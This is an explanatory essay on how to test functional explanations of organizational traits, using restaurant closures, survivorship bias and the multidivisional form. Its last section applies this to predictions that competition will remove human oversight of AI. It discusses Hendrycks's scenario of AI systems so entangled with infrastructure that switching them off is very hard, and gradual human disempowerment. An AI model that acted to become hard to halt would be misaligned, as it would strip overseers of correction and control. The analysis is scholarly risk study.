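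Alchian argued that this kind of learning is difficult when conditions change between trials, because a manager can't compare the results. Losses may have fallen because of the second signature or because the forgers moved on. He concluded that people can then judge an action only as tolerable or intolerable, and can't gradually find the best one. This doesn't undermine Van Parijs's reply, because managers who change a rule only when results become intolerable need only make that distinction.

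But the reply gives little support to an explanation of the rule by competition, because the extra speed comes from managers changing the rules of surviving firms. Anyone who relies on that speed is explaining the rule by reinforcement instead of selection, and needs evidence that managers noticed the losses and responded to them.

### Specialist and generalist restaurants

Measuring selection directly requires following firms with different traits and recording which ones close. In 1983 the sociologists John Freeman and Michael Hannan published a study of this kind on restaurants in 18 Californian cities, where the trait was the breadth of a restaurant's business. According to AcaWiki's *Niche width and the dynamics of organizational populations*, a summary of their article, they coded features of each menu and counted a restaurant as a specialist if it had a small menu built around a single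 type of food. They chose cities that differed as much as possible in how demand varied over the year.

Singh and Lumsden explain that Freeman and Hannan distinguished two aspects of that variation. *Variability* is how far demand swings around its average. *Grain* is how the swings are spaced. A fine-grained environment has many small swings, as in a town whose trade rises and falls every few weeks. A coarse-grained environment has a few large ones, as in a town that depends on a single long tourist season.

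The usual view among organization theorists was that generalists do better wherever demand is highly variable, because they spread their risks. Freeman and Hannan predicted this only for coarse-grained environments. Where the grain is fine, they expected specialists to close less often even if demand varied a great deal, because a specialist can ride out a bad spell that ends quickly. (The predictions assume that typical swings are large compared with what a single type of restaurant can cope with.)

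| Environment | Usual view: who closes less often | Freeman and Hannan's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained, high variability | Generalists | Specialists |
| Coarse-grained, high variability | Generalists | Generalists |
| Low variability, either grain | No advantage for generalists | Specialists |

The data supported the predictions strongly in coarse-grained environments but only weakly in fine-grained ones. This support is weaker than it seems, because the two theories disagree most clearly about fine-grained environments with high variability. Singh and Lumsden judged the evidence consistent with Freeman and Hannan's theory but called for more studies that test it directly against the usual view.

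In 1987, Herriott disputed the theory's prediction itself, arguing that a coarse-grained, highly variable environment should favour a generalist made up of specialist parts. For example, a company might own a seafood restaurant for the summer and a soup kitchen for the winter instead of one restaurant with a long menu. Freeman and Hannan replied that restaurants, unlike multinational conglomerates, are simple organizations and are unlikely to take this form.

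Muller and Woods report that in Hannan and Freeman's research in the 18 cities, 14 per cent of a random sample of restaurants closed over three years and another 12 per cent changed owners but stayed open. Counting a change of owner as a failure raises the failure rate from 14 to 26 per cent, but some owners sell for reasons unrelated to the restaurant's success. If the feature being explained is the menu, a change of owner matters only if the new owner didn't keep it.

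The overall closure rate also limits how fast selection could have worked. If half the restaurants were specialists and only generalists closed, 28 per cent of generalists would have closed in three years. Even at that rate, specialists would have needed about 20 years to go from half of restaurants to 90 per cent. With any realistic difference in closure rates, the change would have taken longer.

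Selection may be faster among new firms. In Muller and Woods's own study of three markets, 27 per cent of restaurants failed in their first year and about 60 per cent within five. Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that new organizations are fragile because their members are still learning their jobs and customers already know the established competitors. So closures are most likely to spread traits that firms have from the day they open. A firm that adopts the two-signature rule in its tenth year has already survived the most dangerous period without it.

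Even where the closure rates fit the predictions, they show only that menu breadth is correlated with a restaurant's chance of closing, not that it affects that chance. Better managers might prefer one kind of menu and also run restaurants that last longer. Later research gives some reason to worry about this. *Niche width revisited* (2006) reports that a broad niche lowers firms' exit rate once the analysis adjusts for differences in their behavior.

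Closures also don't show that selection made either type more common. Selection could do that only if restaurants kept their menus for long enough and new restaurants resembled the survivors. Firms in other industries do change how broad they are. *Dynamics of Niche Width and Resource Partitioning* (Dobrev, Kim and Hannan, 2001) examines changes in the breadth of car makers' business in France, Germany and Great Britain, as well as their deaths. A restaurant owner can change a menu far more easily than a car maker can change its range of models, so a history of menu changes would be as important as the list of closures.

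## Rule out survivorship bias and rival explanations

Freeman and Hannan could count closures because they followed the restaurants for several years. Someone who visited the same cities afterwards would have found only the restaurants still open, and could not have known whether the closed ones had offered the same menus. Most people who explain a trait by survival also look only at firms that have lasted, notice what they share, and conclude that it helped them last.

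Survivorship bias is the error that comes from leaving out the organizations that failed. Krakovsky (2004) reports that Jerker Denrell, who studies how organizations learn, teaches it with the deliberately silly example that all successful executives brush their teeth. Unsuccessful executives do too. The mistake is harder to spot in the common advice to concentrate on a single core business, which popular authors support by listing successful companies that did so. Denrell replies that some companies that concentrate on one product do very badly, and he points to Kodak and Xerox.

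### How a gamble comes to look profitable

Leaving out failures is especially harmful because they aren't a random sample of firms. Denrell showed in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that a risky practice can look beneficial among surviving organizations even if it has no relation to performance among all the organizations that tried it.

In a hypothetical industry, a thousand cautious firms each earn a 5 per cent return. Another thousand firms gamble. Half of these earn 25 per cent, and the other half lose 15 per cent and close.

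| | Cautious firms | Risky firms |
|---|---|---|
| Firms at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average return of all of them | 5% | 5% |
| Firms still open afterwards | 1,000 | 500 |
| Average return of those still open | 5% | 25% |
| Share of the firms still open | Two thirds | One third |

The gamble doesn't raise the average return, because (25 − 15)/2 = 5. But anyone who surveys the 1,500 remaining firms will find that the risky ones earn five times as much as the cautious ones. A manager who copies the risky firms for this reason takes on an even chance of ruin.

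Denrell's paper identifies practices that this illusion makes look better than they are, such as acting on poor information and putting all of a firm's resources in one place. Both make results vary more, so the surviving firms that use them tend to have done very well. Denrell got the idea at a seminar on people who had started several companies. The speaker described them as unusually persistent and good at winning support for projects that others doubted. Denrell realized that people also need these qualities to fail spectacularly, since someone who gives up early or persuades nobody can't lose very much money.

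Survivorship bias can also make a protective trait look harmful. In the earlier example of a hundred firms, forty of the fifty with the two-signature rule and twenty of the fifty without it were still open after twenty years. Suppose that forgeries caused the whole difference and that the rule costs each firm $2,000 a year in delays. The twenty surviving firms without the rule are the ones that no forger ruined, so each earns $2,000 a year more than a similar firm with the rule. A consultant who compared only the sixty survivors' earnings would advise everyone to drop the rule, although it had doubled a firm's chance of surviving.

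Failures can also disappear without any firm closing. Krakovsky notes that companies with an unsuccessful strategy often just change it. If twenty firms try the two-signature rule and fifteen drop it because of the delays, a survey of current users will reach only the five that like it. Even good records of failures may not help if people read them with the outcome in mind. Denrell observed that people tend to call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it turned out badly.

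### Luck and long survival

The firms that did best or lasted longest may not be the safest ones to learn from. Denrell and Chengwei Liu argued in 2012 that the top performers can be less able than the people just below them. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes their model, in which performance depends on ability and on how strongly early success leads to more success. If people differ more in how strongly early success helps them than in ability, an extreme result mostly indicates early luck that led to further success.

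Liu and Tsay illustrate this with 8,297 musical acts that appeared in the American Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. When an act reached the top 20, its next single peaked on average between 40 and 45. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 tended to do best with their next single.

In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found a similar pattern in survival by simulating industries of fifty firms. Each firm's performance is its skill, which is 1 or 0 with equal probability, plus a random luck term that stays fixed for the firm's life. In every period, the worst-performing 10 per cent of firms close and new ones replace them. If luck follows a normal distribution, the share of skilled firms keeps rising. If luck follows a long-tailed distribution, in which extreme luck is rare but not vanishingly rare, the share rises at first and then falls back towards a half.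 Firms that have survived a hundred periods are then less likely to be skilled than firms that have survived twenty.

The reason is that the standard for survival keeps rising as weak firms leave. Since a firm's luck never changes, its survival tells us only that its performance is above the current standard, c. The probability that such a firm is skilled is:

P(skilled | performance > c) = P(luck > c − 1) / [P(luck > c − 1) + P(luck > c)]

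The table shows this calculation for a standard normal distribution and for the long-tailed distribution in the simulation, a t-distribution with one degree of freedom.

| Standard for survival (c) | Skilled share of survivors, normal luck | Skilled share of survivors, long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 60% |
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 2 | 87% | 63% |
| 4 | 98% | 57% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 53% |

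To pass a standard of 10, a skilled firm needs luck above 9 and an unskilled firm needs luck above 10. With the long-tailed distribution, nine out of ten firms with luck above 9 also have luck above 10, so skill only slightly improves a firm's chance of passing.

The result depends on each firm's luck lasting from one period to the next. When the simulated firms drew new luck every period, the skilled share kept rising under both distributions, because each period was a new test. A century of survival is therefore decent evidence of ability in a business where luck changes every year, but poor evidence if the firm has relied ever since its first year on a mining concession it won then. In that case, its two-signature rule deserves little credit for the firm's survival.

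### Biased evidence and real selection

The closure of 500 of the industry's 2,000 firms had two effects that people easily confuse. It reduced the share of risky firms from a half to a third, so competitive selection explains why most of the remaining firms are cautious. This change in the industry would have happened even if nobody had been looking. The closures also left a misleading sample, because gambling looks wise to anyone who studies only the survivors. An observer could solve this problem with the evidence by finding the records of the closed firms.

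For this reason, survivorship bias is a good objection only to arguments that leave out the failures. Someone who says that forty of fifty firms with the rule lasted, against twenty of fifty without it, has already counted them. The objection applies if the person knows only that forty of the sixty firms open today have the rule, because eighty firms may have started with the rule and twenty without it. In that case, half of the firms with the rule have closed and none of the others have, so the rule has become less common, even though two thirds of the remaining firms have it.

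Choosing which traits to explain can introduce a similar bias. In a summary of his research, Denrell warns that studying only widely diffused practices, or only large and successful industries, can produce spurious findings. Suppose a hundred useless payment rules become more or less common by chance, and ten end up in most firms. A researcher who tries to explain those ten could probably think of a benefit for each, and would never hear of the other ninety, which might have had equally plausible benefits.

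### Selection of a trait and selection for it

Even when a researcher has counted every failure and the trait did become more common because organizations without it closed more often, the trait may have had no effect on which organizations closed. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2008) distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. There is selection of a trait when individuals with it have higher average fitness than individuals without it. There is selection for the trait when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better.

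Sober explained the difference with a child's toy. *From Toys to Games* describes it as a container holding balls of different sizes and colours, with several platforms whose holes get narrower towards the base. If all the smallest balls are green, only green balls reach the bottom when someone shakes the toy. This is selection of green balls but selection for small ones, because a small ball painted red would have fallen through just as easily.

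The two-signature rule could spread in the same way as the colour green. Suppose a popular accounting handbook recommends both a second signature and a six-month cash reserve. A hundred firms follow the handbook and a hundred others do neither. A recession then closes ten firms in the first group and fifty-five in the second, because more firms without the reserve run out of cash. The share of firms with the two-signature rule rises from a half to two thirds (90 of 135), entirely because of the closures. But there was selection for the reserves and only selection of the rule, which spread because the same firms had both. This is a variety of the third-factor problem, except that here survival did spread the trait.

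Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini thought the distinction fails when two traits always occur together. Hearts, for example, pump blood and make a thumping noise. If every animal with one trait has the other, they argued, natural selection cannot favour pumping over thumping, because it has no mind to tell them apart. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replied that selection for a trait is a matter of what causes what, and that experimenters can separate causes that always occur together in nature. They could stop a heart from pumping but leave it thumping, or muffle the noise and let it pump. Geneticists do something similar when they disable one of two linked genes, then the other, then both.

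Sober's reply seems to settle whether there is a fact of the matter, but it also shows how much evidence a claimant needs. If every firm with the rule also has the reserve, no amount of data on closures will separate their effects. Somebody has to find or create firms that have one but not the other.

Selection for the rule would still not tell us which of its effects mattered. Sober calls a trait an adaptation *for* some task only if the trait evolved through selection for it, and there was selection for it because it performed that task. Applied to the rule, this gives three claims of increasing strength:

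- Firms with the rule survived more often.
- They did so because of the rule.
- The rule had this effect because it blocked forgeries, and not because it trained future managers.

Each claim could be true even if the next is false. An experiment on today's firms can show only what the rule does now, which may differ from what it did when it was spreading.

Garson's distinction between individuals and populations applies here too. Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, recalls Sober's view that natural selection cannot, even in principle, explain why an individual organism has its traits. Something other than closures must have brought the rule into each firm, and if that cause was common enough, it may account for the whole pattern.

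### Rival explanations

The firm may have inherited the rule from the period when it was founded. In *Constructing Social Theories*, Stinchcombe treats this as a separate type of explanation, which he calls *historicist*. Some cause creates a practice, and the practice's existence in each period then causes it to exist in the next, even if the original cause disappears. If banks demanded two signatures in the 1970s, firms founded then may still train each new clerk to collect both because the last clerk did.

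Stinchcombe discusses sunk costs (money already spent that a firm can't recover) as one source of this permanence. Suppose a firm's payment software requires two signatures and costs $10,000 a year more to run than a rival program that requires one. Switching would cost $150,000 and save only $100,000 over the new program's ten-year life, so the firm keeps its old program. A new firm has nothing to replace, so it buys the cheaper program. The industry will then contain old firms with the two-signature rule and young firms without it, which is the same pattern we would see if the rule helped firms survive. The date of founding is the better explanation if firms of the same age have the same rule whether or not they face much fraud.

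Imitation and compulsion can also make firms alike. Buchko (1990), in *Institutional Isomorphism and Homogeneity of Business Strategy in Organization Fields*, traces imitation to uncertainty and compulsion to firms' dependence on one another. A manager who doesn't know how to prevent fraud copies a neighbouring firm, while one who depends on a lender does what the lender asks. If the two-signature rule spread by imitation, it should have passed between firms whose managers know each other, including firms with little risk of forgery. If a law or a bank imposed it, nearly all the affected firms should have adopted it within a short time, and it should not have spread beyond the law's jurisdiction or the bank's customers.

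Explanations of the modern corporation often overlook the law. In *History, Sociology, and Theories of Organization*, Zald (1988) criticizes organizational theorists for treating the corporation's development as the necessary and efficient result of complexity under competition. Around 1900, German law encouraged cartels, and Japanese banks belonged to trading groups, so firms in both countries competed and raised money differently from American firms. Zald also points out that a large firm can control its staff in several ways, such as through detailed accounts, well-designed incentives, or a strong shared culture. A theory that treats one of these as necessary has to explain how firms elsewhere managed with less of it.

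The people in charge may keep a trait because it suits them. A finance director might favour the two-signature rule because it gives the finance department a veto over everyone else's spending. In *Microanalytic Business History*, the economist Oliver Williamson objects to explanations of this kind because theories of power predict very little and tend to cover only a change's first effects. An innovation may raise the owners' profits at first, but rivals copy it and returns fall back to the competitive level, so the owners gain no lasting power.

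In a case close to our example, the radical economist Stephen Marglin argued that when bosses ended embezzlement, they changed only how output was divided. Williamson replied that there is an efficiency reason to reform a system open to embezzlement, because total output will be higher, other things equal, where people do what they have promised. This is plausible for the firm as a whole. But Williamson's point about imitation doesn't rule out the finance director's power as an explanation, because the director keeps the veto however many rivals copy the rule. If the power explanation is right, then among firms that face the same amount of fraud, the rule should be more common where finance directors have more influence.

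Finally, the pattern may be due to chance. Suppose that ten of an industry's twenty firms have the two-signature rule, and that ten firms close for reasons unrelated to it. The probability that at least seven of the ten survivors have the rule is about 9 per cent. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, will occur about 18 per cent of the time, and someone could explain it by the advantages of whichever practice is more common among the survivors. In an industry of thousands of firms, chance closures like these would barely change the proportion of firms with the rule.

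Chance can also produce patterns that look like learning. Liu and Tsay note that firms' failure rates rise early in life and then fall, which researchers usually attribute to inexperience followed by learning. The same curve appears in a model where each firm's resources rise and fall at random and the firm closes when they run out. Unlucky firms close early, while lucky ones build up reserves that protect them later. Liu and Tsay conclude that luck should be the default explanation until strong evidence counts against it. That goes too far as a general rule, because an explanation by luck also makes assumptions that may be false. But anyone offering a functional explanation should at least work out how often luck would produce the same result.

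### Why large American firms adopted the multidivisional form

Researchers have tested several of these rival explanations against one another using the *multidivisional form*, or M-form, which became the favoured structure of large American companies during the twentieth century. Under the older *unitary* form, a company has separate departments for production, sales, finance and other functions. A multidivisional company has semi-autonomous divisions for different products, brands or regions, each usually responsible for its own profits. A general office above them monitors their results, divides money among them and plans for the long term.

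The historian Alfred Chandler traced this change in *Strategy and Structure* (1962). He thought the new form succeeded because it freed top executives from routine operations and gave them the time, information and "psychological commitment" for long-term planning. Williamson turned this into an economic theory. In a large unitary company, he argued, top managers are overloaded, and department heads pursue their departments' goals at the company's expense. The general office corrects both problems. It also moves money to the divisions that use it best, so the company works like a miniature capital market.

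This account is clear about the trait, its effect and the beneficiary, but less clear about the feedback mechanism. Managers might have foreseen the benefits, copied successful rivals, or reorganized for other reasons and then seen their companies outlast those that didn't reorganize.

Armour and Teece (1978), in *Organizational Structure and Economic Performance*, tested whether the M-form raised profits by comparing the structure and profitability of a sample of oil companies from 1955 to 1973. While the M-form was still spreading through the industry, companies that had it were more profitable. Once the industry had settled on its structures, the difference disappeared. Williamson's theory predicts this, because an innovation stops giving its users an advantage after their rivals have copied it.

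A useless reorganization could produce the same pattern. Suppose ten well-run companies earn 12 per cent and twenty ordinary ones earn 10 per cent, whatever their structure. If the ten well-run companies adopt the M-form first, it appears to be worth two percentage points. Once seventeen of the ordinary companies adopt it too, the average for the twenty-seven companies with the M-form is about 10.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the three without it, and most of the apparent advantage disappears. Armour and Teece's result supports the efficiency account, but the support would be stronger if the early adopters had been no more profitable than the others before they reorganized. Armour and Teece called for more studies to establish whether the finding was general.

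The sociologist Neil Fligstein asked a different question, which was what led companies to adopt the form. His study, first published in 1985 and reprinted as Fligstein (2000), *The spread of the multidivisional form among large firms, 1919–1979*, covered sixty years and tested five theories. The model that fitted best emphasized key people's ability to change a company's structure in three circumstances:

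- The company pursued a strategy of selling several products, whether related or unrelated, as Chandler's account would lead us to expect.
- Its president had a background in sales or finance.
- Other companies in its industry were changing their structures.

If companies adopted the form only because their operations required it, a president's career history should not matter. Presidents from finance may have favoured the form because they thought of a company as a set of investments, or because it gave people like them more power. But companies that were already diversifying may have chosen such presidents for their skills, in which case the president's background partly reflects the company's needs. Similarly, companies in the same industry may have adopted the form because their managers copied one another, or because they faced the same changes in demand and technology at about the same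 time.

Palmer and colleagues (1993), in *Late Adoption of the Multidivisional Form by Large United-States Corporations*, looked more closely at the 1960s. Companies adopted the multidivisional form more often if they had high debt relative to equity, chief executives with degrees from elite business schools, or directors who sat on other boards with directors of companies that used it. Companies in industries that had shunned the form earlier in the century were still slow to adopt it, as a historicist explanation would predict. Palmer and colleagues also found substantial support for the economic account, but little for a straightforward political one.

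Studies of when companies adopted the M-form disagree about whether they were copying one another. If they were, adoptions should be few at first, speed up as there are more adopters to copy, and slow down when few companies are left to adopt the form. In a simple version of this process, the share of companies that adopt each year is k × (share with the form) × (share without it). With k = 0.5, 4.5 per cent of companies adopt the form in a year when a tenth already have it, 12.5 per cent when half do, and 4.5 per cent when nine tenths do. *The Diffusion of an Administrative Innovation* (1980) reports that a simple model of the kind used for new technologies fitted the M-form's spread well. But *The Adoption of the M-Form Organizational Structure* (1988) reports that the data could not rule out "white noise", meaning that the number of adoptions varied from year to year without a predictable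 pattern.

Neither result is strong evidence for or against imitation. Companies responding independently to their own growing size and diversity could also produce a curve of the right shape, since most grew large in the same decades. Failing to rule out white noise is weak evidence against imitation if only a few companies changed in any one year. Palmer and colleagues' evidence on directors is better because it concerns who was in a position to copy whom.

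Together, these studies make it likely that the M-form suited companies with many products and that they adopted it partly for this reason. Finance, education, personal contacts and industry habits also mattered. The studies give hardly any support to the claim that the form became common because companies without it died. Fligstein and Palmer and colleagues explain how existing companies came to change their structure, and neither explanation includes a count of closures.

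### Tests that separate the explanations

The safest way to avoid survivorship bias is to list every firm that opened in a given year, record each firm's traits at founding and then follow the whole cohort. Because these firms all opened in the same year, the effects of a trait can't be confused with the effects of the founding period.

Tracking a cohort can still mislead if firms adopt the trait after they open. Suppose that a thousand firms open and each year a tenth of the remaining firms close. After five years 590 are left, and half of these, 295, adopt a two-signature rule that has no effect on survival. After another five years, 174 of the adopters are still open, or 59 per cent. So are 174 of the 705 firms that never adopted the rule, or 25 per cent. The rule seems to have more than doubled a firm's chance of surviving, because a firm had to last five years before it could adopt it.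 The researcher should start the clock at the date of adoption and compare the adopters with firms that were open on that date and did not adopt. Both groups then have a survival rate of 59 per cent.

Researchers should include organizations that failed and record why they failed. Business registers, old trade directories and bankruptcy files list many firms that no longer exist. Williamson acknowledges that historical records mainly register successes. He suggests looking for the missing failures by arranging known structures from the most primitive to the most advanced, identifying a form that logically ought to appear in the sequence but doesn't, and searching the archives for firms that tried it.

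Knowing why firms closed is especially useful when a trait has a small effect. The previous section considered a rule that lowers yearly closures from 12 per cent to 11.76 per cent by preventing all closures caused by fraud. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference in one year's overall closures, at the 5 per cent significance level, a researcher would need about 285,000 firms in each group. But if bankruptcy files show which firms closed because of fraud, 5,000 firms in each group may be enough. We would expect about twelve such closures among the firms without the rule and none among the firms with it. If the rule made no difference, the chance of all twelve occurring in the group without it would be about 1 in 4,000.

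**Researchers can compare the same firms before and after a change.** A firm keeps its founder, its industry and much of its staff when it adopts a new rule, so none of these can explain a sudden difference. But firms tend to change their rules after an unusually bad year, and an ordinary year usually follows. Suppose fraud normally costs each firm in a group $20,000 a year. Some firms lose $50,000 one year, adopt the two-signature rule and lose $18,000 the next. If other firms that lost $50,000 kept a single signature and lost $20,000 the next year, the rule accounts for only about $2,000 of the $32,000 improvement. When a change takes years, as the move to divisions can, the researcher also has to decide when "before" ends and "after" begins.

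**Changes that someone outside the firm imposes can help rule out rival explanations.** For example, a bank might start requiring two signatures from all its business customers while a similar bank does not. Careful managers can no longer account for the difference between firms with the rule and firms without it, because the managers didn't choose the rule. The requirement also leaves each firm's cash reserve unchanged, so it separates two traits that the accounting handbook had always kept together. If fatal frauds then fall among the first bank's customers but not the second's, the rule itself is protecting firms.

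That result would still not explain why firms had the rule in the first place. A better test comes when the bank withdraws the requirement, because researchers can then compare exposed and protected firms, as in the earlier example of the forty firms that suspended the rule. If nearly all the firms in both groups keep the rule after the bank stops requiring it, the old requirement has become a historical cause of the kind Stinchcombe described.

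## Restate the claim that competition will remove human oversight of AI

Suppose the firm replaces the clerk who prepares its payments with an AI system but still requires a person to sign. The two-signature rule is now a form of human oversight, meaning people's power to review, correct or stop what an organization's AI systems do. Several writers predict that competition will remove such checks because organizations without them will do better. This is a functional claim like the third colleague's, but it concerns the absence of a safeguard, and most of the evidence for it does not exist yet.

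### Which oversight?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. Some of these practices cost much more than others. Suppose the firm's AI system pays 1,000 invoices a day, and a person needs two minutes to check each one.

| Kind of oversight | What it means in the firm | Routine cost |
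|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision | Someone checks every invoice before the system pays it | About 33 hours of work a day, and every payment waits |
| Checking samples | Someone checks one invoice in fifty afterwards | 40 minutes a day |
| Power to halt | Someone can stop the system and pay invoices another way | Keeping the other way usable |
| Final control | Owners can change the system's purpose or get rid of it, and voters can change the laws that govern it | Board meetings and elections |

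A rival that stops having people approve each invoice saves the wages of more than four people, while removing the off switch saves very little. Competition could therefore eliminate approvals throughout an industry without eliminating companies' ability to stop the AI.

Oversight can also disappear in a different order. A clerk might still approve every invoice in a firm whose owners no longer understand what its systems do. Or the firm might have an off switch that nobody dares to use because the last person who could pay invoices by hand has retired.

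*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes people's practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, which is close to final control at the scale of a society. People can delegate much of their work without losing this ability. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that handing decisions to aligned AI, meaning AI that does what people want, could even increase their effective control. For example, the owners might learn more from a second AI system that reads all 1,000 invoices than from a tired clerk. So the end of human approvals would not confirm a prediction that people will lose final control.

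### Hendrycks on efficiency and selection

An early version of the argument comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He tells it partly as a story, which he calls speculative and far from certain:

1. AI systems become cheaper and more capable, and firms have to use them to keep up with rivals.
2. People check the systems' work carefully at first. Months or years pass without a correction, and then "oversight will be removed in the name of efficiency".
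3. Firms give the systems vaguer tasks, along with access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.
4. Companies and countries that resist lose out to those that don't, and companies with less capable AI copy more capable designs.
5. Some systems become so entangled with power grids, finance or people's private lives that switching them off is very hard.

In this story, firms give up approvals and samples to save money, but they lose the power to halt because using it would disrupt too much else.

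In the form used for the two-signature rule, the trait is running AI without checks, the effect is cheaper and faster work, and the beneficiary is the firm or country. But Hendrycks relies on three feedback mechanisms. The first is reinforcement, in which managers respond to their own firm's results by dropping a check after a quiet year. The second is competitive selection, in which firms that keep their checks fail, and the third is copying.

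These processes can have opposite effects. Suppose that in any month an AI system has a 1 per cent chance of making a $10 million error, and that a check costing $50,000 a month would catch it. The check is worth having because it prevents an average loss of $100,000 a month. Yet about 89 per cent of firms will go a year without an error. If their managers conclude that the check is useless, reinforcement will remove it from most of the industry. Errors will then bankrupt some of the firms that dropped the check, and selection will favour those that kept it.

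The two processes favor the same outcome only if the check costs a firm more than it saves. Hendrycks makes this more plausible by assuming that the systems are highly skilled, but he doesn't compare the cost of checking with the cost of rare disasters.

He argues in more detail that natural selection will act on AI systems themselves. He uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. AI systems plausibly meet all three, since developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and drop those that few people use. But meeting these conditions implies only that some designs will spread. If customers refuse to buy systems they can't halt, systems with an off switch will spread.

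Hendrycks replies that developers' desire for performance has so far outweighed safety. He points to the change from chess programs whose rules people could read to systems that learn for themselves and that even their makers don't fully understand. That change makes oversight harder, but it isn't an example of a firm that dropped oversight and then outlasted its rivals.

Hendrycks also notes that millions of generations of AI could pass within a human lifetime, but faster generations of software don't make firms go bankrupt any faster. With the two-point gap in yearly survival used earlier for the two-signature rule, closures alone would still take about 98 years to make unchecked AI nearly universal. His argument works only if the survival gap is much larger or managers copy one another.

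### Two claims in *Gradual Disempowerment*

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) are concerned more with what happens when economies, states and cultures no longer depend on people than with the character of AI systems. They distinguish two ways people keep these social systems roughly in line with human interests. One is explicit, such as voting or boycotting a company. The other is implicit, because the systems can't run without human labour and thought. The researchers suspect that the implicit influence matters more and that people overlook it because it has always been there.

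States, for instance, have needed workers, taxes, soldiers and a population that mostly obeys the law without coercion. Following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence encouraged states to pay for schools and extend political rights. They contrast these states with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can therefore be less responsive to their citizens.

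The paper predicts that firms with strict human oversight will probably be at a significant disadvantage and may become uncompetitive. So it makes two functional claims, which need separate mechanisms.

| | Claim about the past | Claim about the future |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | Institutions that serve people, such as public schools and political rights | Letting AI systems decide without strict oversight |
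| Effect | Skilled workers, willing soldiers, taxes and compliance | Faster, better and cheaper decisions |
| Beneficiary | The state | The firm |
| Feedback mechanism | Rulers who neglect their people face revolt, officials who refuse orders, or stronger rival states | Firms with strict oversight lose business, and investors prefer firms that can grow without hiring people |

Either of the two claims could be true without the other. Political rights may have spread because of religious and moral movements, and competition may still eliminate the second signature. Or states may have extended rights because they needed soldiers, but firms will keep their checks because insurers insist on them. It is easy to take the first claim as evidence for the second when reading *Position*, the version for a machine-learning conference, because its summary for general readers puts them only a few sentences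 apart.

The claim about the past has a gap that Hempel would have recognized. A state's need for labour doesn't explain why it would provide schools and votes, since it could use forced labour instead. Kulveit and colleagues partly fill this gap by pointing to the threat of revolt and the ability of soldiers and police to refuse orders. The rentier states help too, because they need labour less, and a consequence law has to cover such cases.

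The inference from past to future is weaker. According to the conference summary, institutions have stayed in line with human interests *only* because they needed human participation. But a practice can outlive its original cause. Courts, constitutions and habit may now sustain voting rights, much as old software can keep requiring a second signature after the bank stops asking for one. And even if the need for educated citizens still supported public schools, they wouldn't close just because that need disappeared. Somebody would have to want the money for something else and be able to take it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that rivalry between states could provide the motive, and that governments with automated police and armies would have less to fear from the public.

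Kulveit and colleagues list four pressures on firms: competition, the ease of copying AI systems compared with training people, lighter regulation of AI than of labour, and falling investment in human skills once people expect automation. Most of these explain why firms would employ fewer people. A firm with no clerks could still have owners who can switch its systems off, so only competition bears directly on oversight. Falling investment in skills would matter later, by leaving fewer people able to oversee AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. If so, oversight would fail even in a monopoly whose owners wanted to keep it.

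### When dependence on people protects them

Both parts of that argument treat dependence as a protection, on the grounds that institutions serve the people they can't do without. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines a similar idea for AI systems in a formal model and finds that dependence is not enough protection.

In the model, related AI systems share software and equipment, so a single fault can hit all of them at once. Some copies use part of their resources to serve people, while the others use all of theirs to replicate. After a fault, people help restore the copies and may favour those that served them.

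Some invented numbers show how this can reward service. In nine periods out of ten, each self-directed copy turns into 2 copies, and each copy that serves people turns into 1.6. In the remaining period a fault strikes. Only a tenth of the self-directed copies survive it, but people restore all the copies that served them. If f is the share of copies that serve people, the whole group multiplies by 2 − 0.4f in an ordinary period and by 0.1 + 0.9f in a bad one. Because growth compounds, the group with the highest average logarithm wins in the long run:

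0.9 × ln(2 − 0.4f) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 + 0.9f)

The group grows fastest at f = 0.4, by about 60 per cent per period. It would grow by 48 per cent if no copies served people and by 53 per cent if all of them did. Selection therefore favours having some copies serve people, although no AI system in the model cares about people or plans ahead.

The advantage vanishes if people restore all copies equally, because serving people then puts a copy at a disadvantage and brings it nothing extra. With these numbers, it also vanishes once about 36 per cent of the self-directed copies can survive a fault unaided. People could still help the AI systems at that point, but not enough to offset the disadvantage of serving people.

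Lo and Zhao's general point, that a benefit shared by every competitor gives no advantage to the one that provides it, also helps in judging *Gradual Disempowerment*. A state that educates children can later tax them and recruit them into its army, so it gets back much of the benefit. A firm that keeps staff it could replace also keeps them spending, but most of that money goes to other firms. The state's need for capable citizens could therefore help to explain public schools, but the economy's need for consumers gives no single firm a reason to keep such staff.

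### Duvenaud on competition between states

David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, took the argument about states further in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview published in January 2026. He said that Western states had treated their people well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and because freedom, private property and self-determination were the best way to produce growth. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, compared this to evolution, saying that liberal democracy spread because it was economically fit and gave countries more production, research and military power. Duvenaud agreed, and added that once people do hardly any of the work, states that let them participate meaningfully will probably be at a disadvantage.

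His reason is that citizens who live on a universal basic income can get ahead only by campaigning for a larger payment. Many would become full-time activists, and politics would become less stable. Governments that restricted their citizens' power would avoid this trouble.

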